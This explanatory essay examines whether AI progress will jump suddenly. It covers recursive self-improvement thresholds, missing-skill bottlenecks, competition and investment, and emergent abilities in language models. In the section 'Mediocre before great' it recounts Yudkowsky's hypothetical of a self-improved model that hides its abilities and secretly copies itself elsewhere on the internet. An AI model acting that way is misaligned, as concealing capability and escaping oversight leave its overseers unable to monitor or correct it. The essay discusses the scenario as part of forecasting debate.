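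Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of gains early, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He also doubts that any loop can keep getting shorter forever. In a 1985 model, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is impossible if each generation takes some minimum time, and Ord thinks growth would probably settle into a faster exponential instead. That would still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

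### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom put a related idea into a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the system improves at the same pace. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own actions, rather than people's work on it, drive most of its improvement.

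The crossover and k = 1 are different thresholds. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort. When AI's contribution grows from 90 units to 110, it passes the crossover, but total effort rises only from 190 to 210. Whether progress then accelerates depends on recalcitrance. If improvements get harder faster than the AI gets better at making them, progress slows even if AI does nearly all the work.

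Bostrom thought AI might well become easier to improve around human level. A new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. He also expected its success to attract investment, which would increase the effort going into improving it. He concluded that takeoff would probably take between minutes and years.

The guide doesn't accept this. One comment on it makes the same point about cheap hardware as AI Impacts, and adds that developers would also have used the internet's text long before AI reached human level. Developers did this by first training language models on huge amounts of that text.

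The guide also discusses how a project could come to supply most of its own inputs. If Google made searching 10 percent faster and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 percent of their time, far too little to start an explosion. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products improved nearly everything its staff did. AI that writes code and runs experiments comes much closer to doing this than a search engine does.

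### Mediocre before great

Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. He noted that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the critical one, but only an hour earlier. He also pointed out that people took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their mental tools to barely able to build AI. That is almost no time on the scale of evolution, and he thought the equivalent for AI might be a month or even an hour.

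Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. If people need a year to double AI's capability, AI should take over the work when it also needs about a year, not ten seconds. If some AI could set off an intelligence explosion in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started then. He expects the doubling time to shrink continuously, for example from 12 months to 6 and then 3. Even so, if every doubling took half as long as the last, the whole series would be over within two years.

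Christiano's argument assumes that AI gets better at research in small steps and that developers use each version for research as soon as it helps. He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then later started. AI's ability to help would have grown in the meantime, so k could go from well below 1 to well above it almost at once.

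Yudkowsky's argument depends on either a buildup like that or a very short loop. In one scenario he sketched, a company has a new model redesign itself, gets a much better model, and gives that one ten times as much computing power. The improved model realizes that it should hide its abilities, then secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet.

So far the evidence favors Christiano. Developers already have AI write code for new AI systems and run experiments, so they are using most of the help it can give, and training a better model still takes months. Neither fact rules out an AI later finding a much shorter cycle of self-improvement.

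### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to work out which side of the threshold AI research is on. He asks whether progress could keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. In his model, this requires improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

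If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows. The slower of the two improvements therefore sets the long-run pace.

Tadepalli calculates a "return" for each, which corresponds to k. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability return is the same measure for the most research that people and AI could produce if AI labor were unlimited. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, so that each doubling of research brings more than enough improvement to produce the next.

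Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, because efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. He puts the capability return at 3.45. To get this figure, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. He also estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that previously only people could do.

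These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 56 percent of them the efficiency return was above 1, and in 85 percent the capability return was. In 49 percent both were, which is close to the product of the two figures. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

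The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion. It omits fully automated research and the boost from AI with better research judgment than any person, which could make one more likely.

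A result this close to the threshold implies a gradual crossing, although Tadepalli calls efficiency progress "knife-edge". By his formula, with a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent. Doubling the growth rate would take about 14 doublings of research, or 20,000 times as much. With a return of 0.99, the growth rate would fall by less than 1 percent per doubling of research. A sharp takeoff would require a return far above 1. At 2.21, the top of his 95 percent range for the lower of the two returns, the growth rate would more than double with each doubling of research.

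In this model, crossing the threshold changes whether the growth rate rises or falls from then on, but capability does not jump. The change is hard to see at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a lot of human effort and computing power can produce fast progress below the threshold, while a process above it can look like an ordinary acceleration. Telling them apart requires estimating the feedback over several development cycles and how much harder new improvements are getting. If each cycle takes six months, observing four takes two years, and a strong feedback loop could change AI a great deal in that time.

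## Could supplying one missing skill make an AI far more capable?

In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do only part of the research has to wait for people to do the rest. This dependence on people could lead to a jump in capability even without recursive self-improvement. An AI that lacks one of the skills a job requires may be of little use on its own, however good it is at the others. When developers supply the last skill, the AI can suddenly do the whole job, and by then it may be far better than people at most of it.

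Supplying one missing skill could plausibly make an AI far more capable, because current AI is so uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls leading models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. AI Impacts calls this reasoning the argument from uneven skills and uses self-driving cars as an example. By the time these cars are safe enough to drive anywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they become common.

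### Two ways to model a missing skill

The economist Michael Kremer modeled work of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If each of ten steps goes right 99 percent of the time, the job succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the success rate of one step drops to 10 percent, the job succeeds 9 percent of the time.

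Superhuman skill can't be measured as a probability of success relative to a person who already succeeds every time, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose instead that output is the product of ten skill levels, and a person is at 1 on each. An AI at 2 on nine skills and 0 on the tenth produces nothing. Raising the tenth to 0.01 lets it produce about five times as much as a person, and raising it to 1 lets it produce 512 times as much. With the other nine skills fixed, output is proportional to the tenth, so it jumps only if the tenth skill jumps.

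Amdahl's law deals with time instead of quality. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that they can share, so the rest limits the total gain. If p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A hypothetical research project has ten steps that each take people ten days. AI does each step it can handle 100 times faster, in about two and a half hours, and people do the rest.

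| Steps AI can do | Days for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Each step that AI takes over saves the same 9.9 days, but the last one raises output the most because only 10.9 days are left by then. Automating it cuts the project to one day, so a team that had been finishing 33 such projects a year could finish 365.

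The table also assumes that AI goes straight from no help on the tenth step to doing it 100 times faster. The jump would be much smaller if there were stages in between. If AI first helped people do that step twice as fast, the project would run 17 times faster than it originally did. If it then helped them do the step ten times as fast, the project would run 53 times faster than it originally did.

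AI research resembles this project in some ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a chain that runs from designing an improvement to building it into a new model, and notes that failure at any point can hold up the rest. It also names computing power as a limit. Suppose that five of the 90 days in the first nine steps go to experiments that cannot run faster on the available chips. AI that does those nine steps would then make the project 6.3 times faster, and AI that does all ten would make it 17 times faster. The last skill would therefore multiply the project's speed by less than three, compared with 11 in the original example.

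### How far the missing skills have come

The missing skill may be lasting memory, which would let an AI learn on the job. A new employee improves over months of practice and correction, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this limitation prevents AI from replacing many workers, and he expected a large discontinuity in the value of models once developers solve it. Developers have mostly worked around the problem by letting models save notes and take longer inputs. Notes can record a fact or an instruction, but they are a poor substitute for practice. Progress on lasting memory is hard to measure because most benchmarks start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

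The ability to finish long projects is easier to track, and the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured rose quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so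 the agents themselves could have improved less than these figures suggest.

Success varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project required one task of each type, and failures on the two were unrelated, agents would complete about 20 percent of such projects unaided. Perfect monitoring would raise that share to 25 percent, whereas raising the success rate on coding to 79 percent would bring it to 62 percent.

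Many people consider research judgment, often called "taste", the most important missing skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of it. Models designed experiments and interpreted the results for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A model that matched a human expert's score with half the computing power counted as having twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

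On this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn used the models' final scores instead, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no trend break. Both results could be right if the experts' scores level off late in a run, so that a slightly better score would have required much more computing power. Even if taste has been improving faster, it passed the experts' level over a series of better models rather than in a single release.

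Other tests of judgment give less impressive results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that people published in four areas of computer science. The models were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into concrete approaches.

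Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with what people chose to do, so an original idea could count as a miss. The results also suggest that "judgment" covers several skills, which AI may not gain at the same time.

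### Why the gains may be gradual

AI Impacts replies that if uneven skills caused jumps, they should do so whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so the effect must usually be weak. One reason is that a new technology seldom has to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. In the ten-step project, people supply the missing skill, so the work already goes nine times faster before AI can do the last step.

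OpenAI's researchers value their agents even though the agents have obvious gaps. In a survey of 101 of these researchers, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers would not accept that trade if an AI were worth nothing until it had every skill.

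But people can't fill every gap in an AI's skills. AI Impacts points out that a human driver can't make use of a computer's speed if the computer can't drive safely itself. A similar problem arises when researchers have to check agents' work. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday.

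Different jobs also depend on different skills, so AI should overtake people in some kinds of work years before others. *On Jaggedness* distinguishes work in which one success is enough from work in which one failure can be catastrophic. A single correct proof settles a mathematical question, and checking it takes little work, so an AI that usually fails can still be very useful. But a chatbot that talks to vulnerable people has to avoid even rare disasters. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs, according to The Rundown AI. Around the same time, the company's agents were failing at most tasks that involved code for running models, so the two skills could develop independently.

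Developers also have a strong reason to work on whatever is holding AI back most. If AI does nine of the ten steps in less than a day and people take ten days to do the last one, making AI twice as fast saves less than half a day, while helping people work twice as fast saves five days. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts a similar change of emphasis within AI research itself, with engineering becoming less and less of a bottleneck and good ideas becoming more valuable than good execution.

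If such work succeeds gradually, each partial success raises output, so the final step adds little. But more effort does not guarantee partial successes. Lasting memory could arrive all at once if it depends on an insight nobody has had yet, as in the argument about a missing core insight.

### The work between tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that AI will take over the last step. In September 2026, he responded to an Anthropic chart that showed Claude doing a growing share of the company's research tasks by predicting that even complete automation of tasks would not cause a discontinuity in most intellectual jobs. He argued that AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still do the essential "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to formalize.

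Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much users have gained. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, a project he belongs to, reports that the best agents still struggle with such work but calls the findings tentative. Narayanan doesn't base his case on current weaknesses like these because developers may soon overcome them.

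In terms of Amdahl's law, Narayanan expects p to stay below 1. If work between tasks takes up a tenth of a project and AI can't speed it up, AI can't make the whole project more than ten times faster. The software example supports him, since the rest of the work has not sped up as much as coding has. But the example comes from a period when people still did the work between tasks, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI learned to do that too.

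That work may also be shrinking. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted that recursive self-improvement might cause a discontinuity, though he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He wants regulators to focus on AI development that runs without people, because the human bottleneck also helps people stay in control.

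### When a jump would still happen

Given these replies, a large jump requires the missing skill to go from nearly useless to good within a release or two. The lack of that skill must also be holding AI back in many jobs, or the gains will be staggered, and people must be too slow to make up for it. Lasting memory fits these conditions best, because nearly every job depends on it and the current workarounds are crude. Research judgment fits less well, because AI already exceeds experts at some parts of it and lags at others, and the tests so far show improvement spread over many models.

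Small improvements can make a lot of new work possible at once. The programmer Simon Willison thought this happened in late 2025 with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) wrote that the models were only incrementally better but crossed an "invisible capability line", and many far harder coding problems became manageable.

The size of the jump also depends on how far AI's other skills have advanced by the time it gains the last one. In the ten-step project, automating the tenth step raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 10 if AI is ten times faster than people, and from 9.9 to 1,000 if it is 1,000 times faster. The years before such a jump could look uneventful to anyone who tracked only finished projects, because while AI can do only nine steps, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9.

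## Do competition and investment make progress smooth?

Adding a missing insight or skill causes a jump only if nobody has already built something nearly as good. People who expect continuity think somebody usually has, because many people look for an advance that is worth a lot of money, and customers pay for the early, clumsy versions.

### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts at first described jumps worth more than ten years of progress as rare and had verified only about five. By 2020 the group had studied 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production, and had found 63 events that caused such jumps. Grace (2020) judged in *Discontinuous progress in history* that only 15 of these events clearly broke the earlier trend, ten of them by more than a century of progress. She concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not common.

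For any one trend, the chance of a clear, century-sized jump was about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a trend followed for 30 years would have about a 3 percent chance of one. That may be too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But these jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of the progress in a trend.

The type of measure made a large difference. AI Impacts looked at 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, and found 73 jumps, 32 of them worth at least a century of progress. It also looked at six trends that came closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and found only two jumps, both worth less than a century. We would expect this if competition smooths progress mainly in the things customers pay for.

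Two of the largest jumps fit this pattern. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, because it was built to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Six trends are a small sample, though, and she leaves open whether effort makes progress smoother.

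Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted in 2021 that such history is much of a guide to AI. He imagined someone in 1800 learning that new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. That person could not have worked out from the history of ships and buildings whether the bomb would also ignite the atmosphere. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he would start from the historical rate, perhaps 5 percent, and move away from it on learning that the bomb used new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI that would move him far from 5 percent.

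The researcher Carl Shulman thought the record was relevant because it shows that when thousands of people contribute to a field, one idea seldom outweighs all the rest. He said this had been true of computer science too. He expected AI to speed up AI research enormously, but he saw no reason to assume that a single algorithm would also bring a huge leap at the same moment, since that would be a second unlikely event.

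### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that jumps might be rare because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would also transform the world, so the best AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed.

He also puts the argument in terms of money. Suppose a project can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because that AI would earn enormous profits in the meantime.

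If X is $10 billion, for example, the earlier project costs $5 billion. An AI that earned $1.5 billion a month would bring in $9 billion in the six months before the better one appeared, so the investment would pay off even if sales then stopped. The project would break even at about $830 million a month. The same reasoning applies to the $5 billion project, which should have followed a $2.5 billion project six months earlier. Three years before the $10 billion project, someone should have been spending about $160 million. If each project in this series produces an AI somewhat better than the last, no release is far above the trend.

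The earlier AI would still be noticeably weaker. If cheaper chips and better algorithms together double the amount of training a dollar buys each year, the $5 billion project gets only about 35 percent as much effective training as the $10 billion one. Christiano's argument holds only if 35 percent of the training produces a substantial part of the value.

AI Impacts argues that copying the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers can magnify a jump in progress but is unlikely to create one. A new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

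Hanson argues that progress will be gradual because many people contribute to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, his model was the way gears led to steam engines, which led to railroads. Many people improved these technologies over decades, and each invention gave others something to build on.

Suppose AI advances through improvements that each raise performance by 1 percent. Doubling performance then takes about 70 of them. A company with five improvements that nobody else knows about is about 5 percent ahead. To double the best performance in a single release, it would have to collect about 70 in secret. The more that companies publish, copy one another and hire one another's staff, the harder that becomes.

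### What the argument assumes

These arguments assume that buyers recognize what an early version is worth and that investors provide the money in time. They also assume that rivals know roughly the same things, and that the advance can be divided into steps that are each useful.

Nuclear weapons met few of these conditions. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace notes that by the time people understood the possibility, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. A chain reaction also requires a minimum amount of material, so nobody could start with a very small bomb and enlarge it. The United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, far more than anyone had put into explosives research before.

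Christiano regards nuclear weapons as about the most extreme case plausible for AI. He points out that the first bombs took years of work and tens of billions of dollars. He thinks that after a few more years and perhaps as much money again, they offered significantly but not absurdly more destruction per dollar than other weapons. AI Impacts could not establish that they were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. Even this jump may therefore have been modest in terms of cost. But cost made little difference to the danger cities faced, since a single airplane could now destroy one.

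### Bitcoin and the missing forerunner

Yudkowsky's main objection is that having most of a technology often does not bring most of its impact. He gives the example of Bitcoin, which had no smaller forerunner built on nearly the same ideas. He also asked where the earlier company was that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. If AI is like this, the $5 billion project in the example may produce an impressive demonstration that hardly anyone will pay for.

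Regulation can make the gap wider. E-gold, a digital currency that preceded Bitcoin, ran into legal trouble, and Yudkowsky argued that a version 10 percent better would have been just as illegal. Bitcoin succeeded because it was different enough to escape regulators for years. He thinks that in much of the economy, small amounts of cleverness fail in this way, and only an advance large enough to get around the obstacles succeeds.

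Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. He accepts that a few people sometimes make a big advance, particularly in neglected fields such as computer Go before AlphaGo. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost in a field where many people were already competing. He expects such results to become less common as the field grows and the stakes rise.

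Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the Wright brothers for the same reason. Yudkowsky emphasized that the Wrights' airplane flew when earlier machines did not. In Christiano's view, the invention was worth little until other people had greatly improved it, which is also why so few had been working on it. By the time airplanes mattered to the economy, a large industry was improving them.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might start working only when someone learned of a particular trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a neural network in a manageable range. Christiano said this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it to happen to the best systems, because their developers have already found the easy improvements.

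### Secrets and late money

A sudden leap in AI would be more likely if valuable ideas often stayed secret or went unfunded. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, brought up the investor Peter Thiel, who believes that important secrets are still undiscovered. Thiel had done extremely well financially, but Karnofsky did not think that any of his startups with grand plans for the physical world had come close to achieving them. If plausible plans for radical change usually fail, plausible stories about a sudden leap in AI deserve some skepticism too.

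The history of cryptography gives some support to both sides. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can monitor. British intelligence had already discovered the idea and kept it secret, and Ralph Merkle had independently found a less practical method that few people understood or took seriously. They all found this very valuable idea within a few years of one another, but a similar secret could give an AI company a lead of years, which would be enormous in a field where models improve every few months.

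Yudkowsky doubted that investors would act early enough to prevent jumps. Financial markets have far more participants than AI development does, yet they reacted late to the American mortgage crisis and to Covid-19. These examples make it hard to be sure that someone would have funded the $5 billion project. But they do not show how late the funding would come, and a delay of a few months would cause only a small jump.

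Christiano's view depends on spending that grows steadily. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending went from a total of $100 billion over the field's history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano expected that within a few years, it would be very surprising for one clever idea to help more than quadrupling computing power would. The transformer had already helped much more than that. By his reading of the original paper, it matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the training computation for English to German, and about a tenth for English to French. He called this evidence against his view, but predicted that such gains would shrink as more people worked on language models. Yudkowsky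 expected further gains as large as the transformer's.

### How the market treated scaling

GPT-3 shows that investors can be slow to fund a promising technology. OpenAI released it in mid-2020, a little over a year after GPT-2, and Christiano estimated that spending rose about a hundredfold. If companies had already been spending as much on language models as the results justified, such a large increase would not have been worthwhile.

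Estimating the delay requires assuming a normal rate of growth. If budgets would otherwise have tripled every year, a hundredfold increase would have taken about four years, which is about three years longer than the actual gap between the two models. But other companies had built larger models in the meantime, and GPT-3 had only about ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model of its kind. A tenfold increase would have taken about two years at the same rate. The market was therefore roughly two or three years late in investing in scaling, although a different assumption about normal growth would change the figure.

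This kind of catching up gets harder to repeat as spending grows. Christiano observed that spending 100 times more is easy when the new total is $1 million, somewhat hard when it is $100 million, and possible only for the most important tasks when it is $10 billion. Making up for past underinvestment could plausibly have caused jumps when language models were cheap. It is much less likely to cause them now, although an overlooked method still could.

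### Do close rivals mean a smooth frontier?

Competitors have since followed one another closely. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two programming models that Willison singled out in late 2025, came from two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 both companies' models produced original results on long-standing mathematical problems, but on different ones, so it is hard to say how far apart the models were. The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months.

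These gaps are at the short end of what Shulman expected in 2021, when he wrote that the makers of a leading technology are typically months to a few years ahead. They are evidence against the idea that one company will easily keep a decisive method to itself. But large profits do not always attract successful rivals so quickly. Also in 2021, Christiano predicted that competitors would erode the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips, but Nvidia kept its lead and high profit margins through the boom that followed.

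Close competition is weaker evidence that the frontier advances smoothly. If one company's new model set a benchmark record four years ahead of the trend, that would be a four-year jump even if every rival caught up within four months. The companies would still look evenly matched for most of the period.

Catching up is also easier than going first. In a 2021 discussion of an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that it is much easier to do something once another team has done it. A rival that matches a new model in four months may have needed the first company to show that the approach worked. The short gap shows how quickly methods spread, but the rival might have taken much longer to find the method on its own.

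A smooth frontier doesn't require close rivals either, since a company with no serious competition could improve its product a little every month. Finding out whether the frontier has jumped requires comparing each new record with the best earlier result from any company and with the trend before it. By that standard, GPT-3 was a smaller jump than it looked beside GPT-2, because other companies had already improved on GPT-2.

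## Do language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow?

GPT-3 also provided the best-known evidence for another kind of jump, because some of its skills were almost absent from smaller versions of the same model. If skills can appear this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and get abilities that nobody foresaw.

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their training loss, which measures how poor the predictions are, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that this pattern holds over more than a ten-million-fold range of scale, but they collected dozens of tasks that did not follow it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so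 nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores on such tasks stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

### Two cases from GPT-3

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0 percent. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 percent.

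The second case is arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion-parameter model added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10 percent of the time, while the full model did so 80.2 percent of the time. The full model had probably not memorized the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems.

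OpenAI trained no version between these two sizes, and the full model used about 13 times as much computation as the next largest, so the scores could have risen gradually over that range. UnifiedQA, a model with only 11 billion parameters that had extra training on other sets of questions, scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, at 48.9 percent. The jump therefore occurred within one family of models and not at the frontier.

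Wei and colleagues also found that model size alone did not determine when an ability appeared. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. Better training data may have been one reason.

Another of their examples bears on the argument about missing insights. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and they suggested a different design. But the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change, so at least in this case the problem was a lack of scale, not a missing insight.

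### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 three Stanford researchers argued that most emergent abilities came from the way people scored the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start with a model whose chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when every token is right, then:

whole-answer accuracy ≈ (accuracy per token)^(number of tokens)

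The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is not strictly true. The arithmetic is the same as in Kremer's model of a job with many steps. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Scoring only whole answers would make a model appear to jump from nearly useless to reliable as it grows, even though the number of wrong tokens declined steadily from the start.

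Small tests make the effect look sharper. A model that gets 30 percent of digits right would produce a correct five-digit answer about once in 400 attempts. On a 100-question test, it would usually score zero and seem to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. Scores improved smoothly when they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest model performed above chance.

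"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergence. More than 92 percent of hand-labeled emergent abilities appeared under one of two methods. One gives credit only when the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

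The second method can hide progress too. A model that gives the right option a 24 percent chance and a wrong one 26 percent gets no credit, but it gets full credit if the right option rises to 27 percent. For LaMDA, the apparent jumps on such questions disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

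The critique explains much of the GPT-3 evidence, but perhaps not all of it. If each three-digit sum is treated as three independent digits, the addition scores imply that accuracy per digit rose from at most 46 percent to about 93 percent. Strict scoring exaggerated this gain, but the gain was still large, and without a model of intermediate size we can't tell how smoothly accuracy rose. Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate, because a sum with any wrong digit is incorrect.

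Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

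On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent. The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

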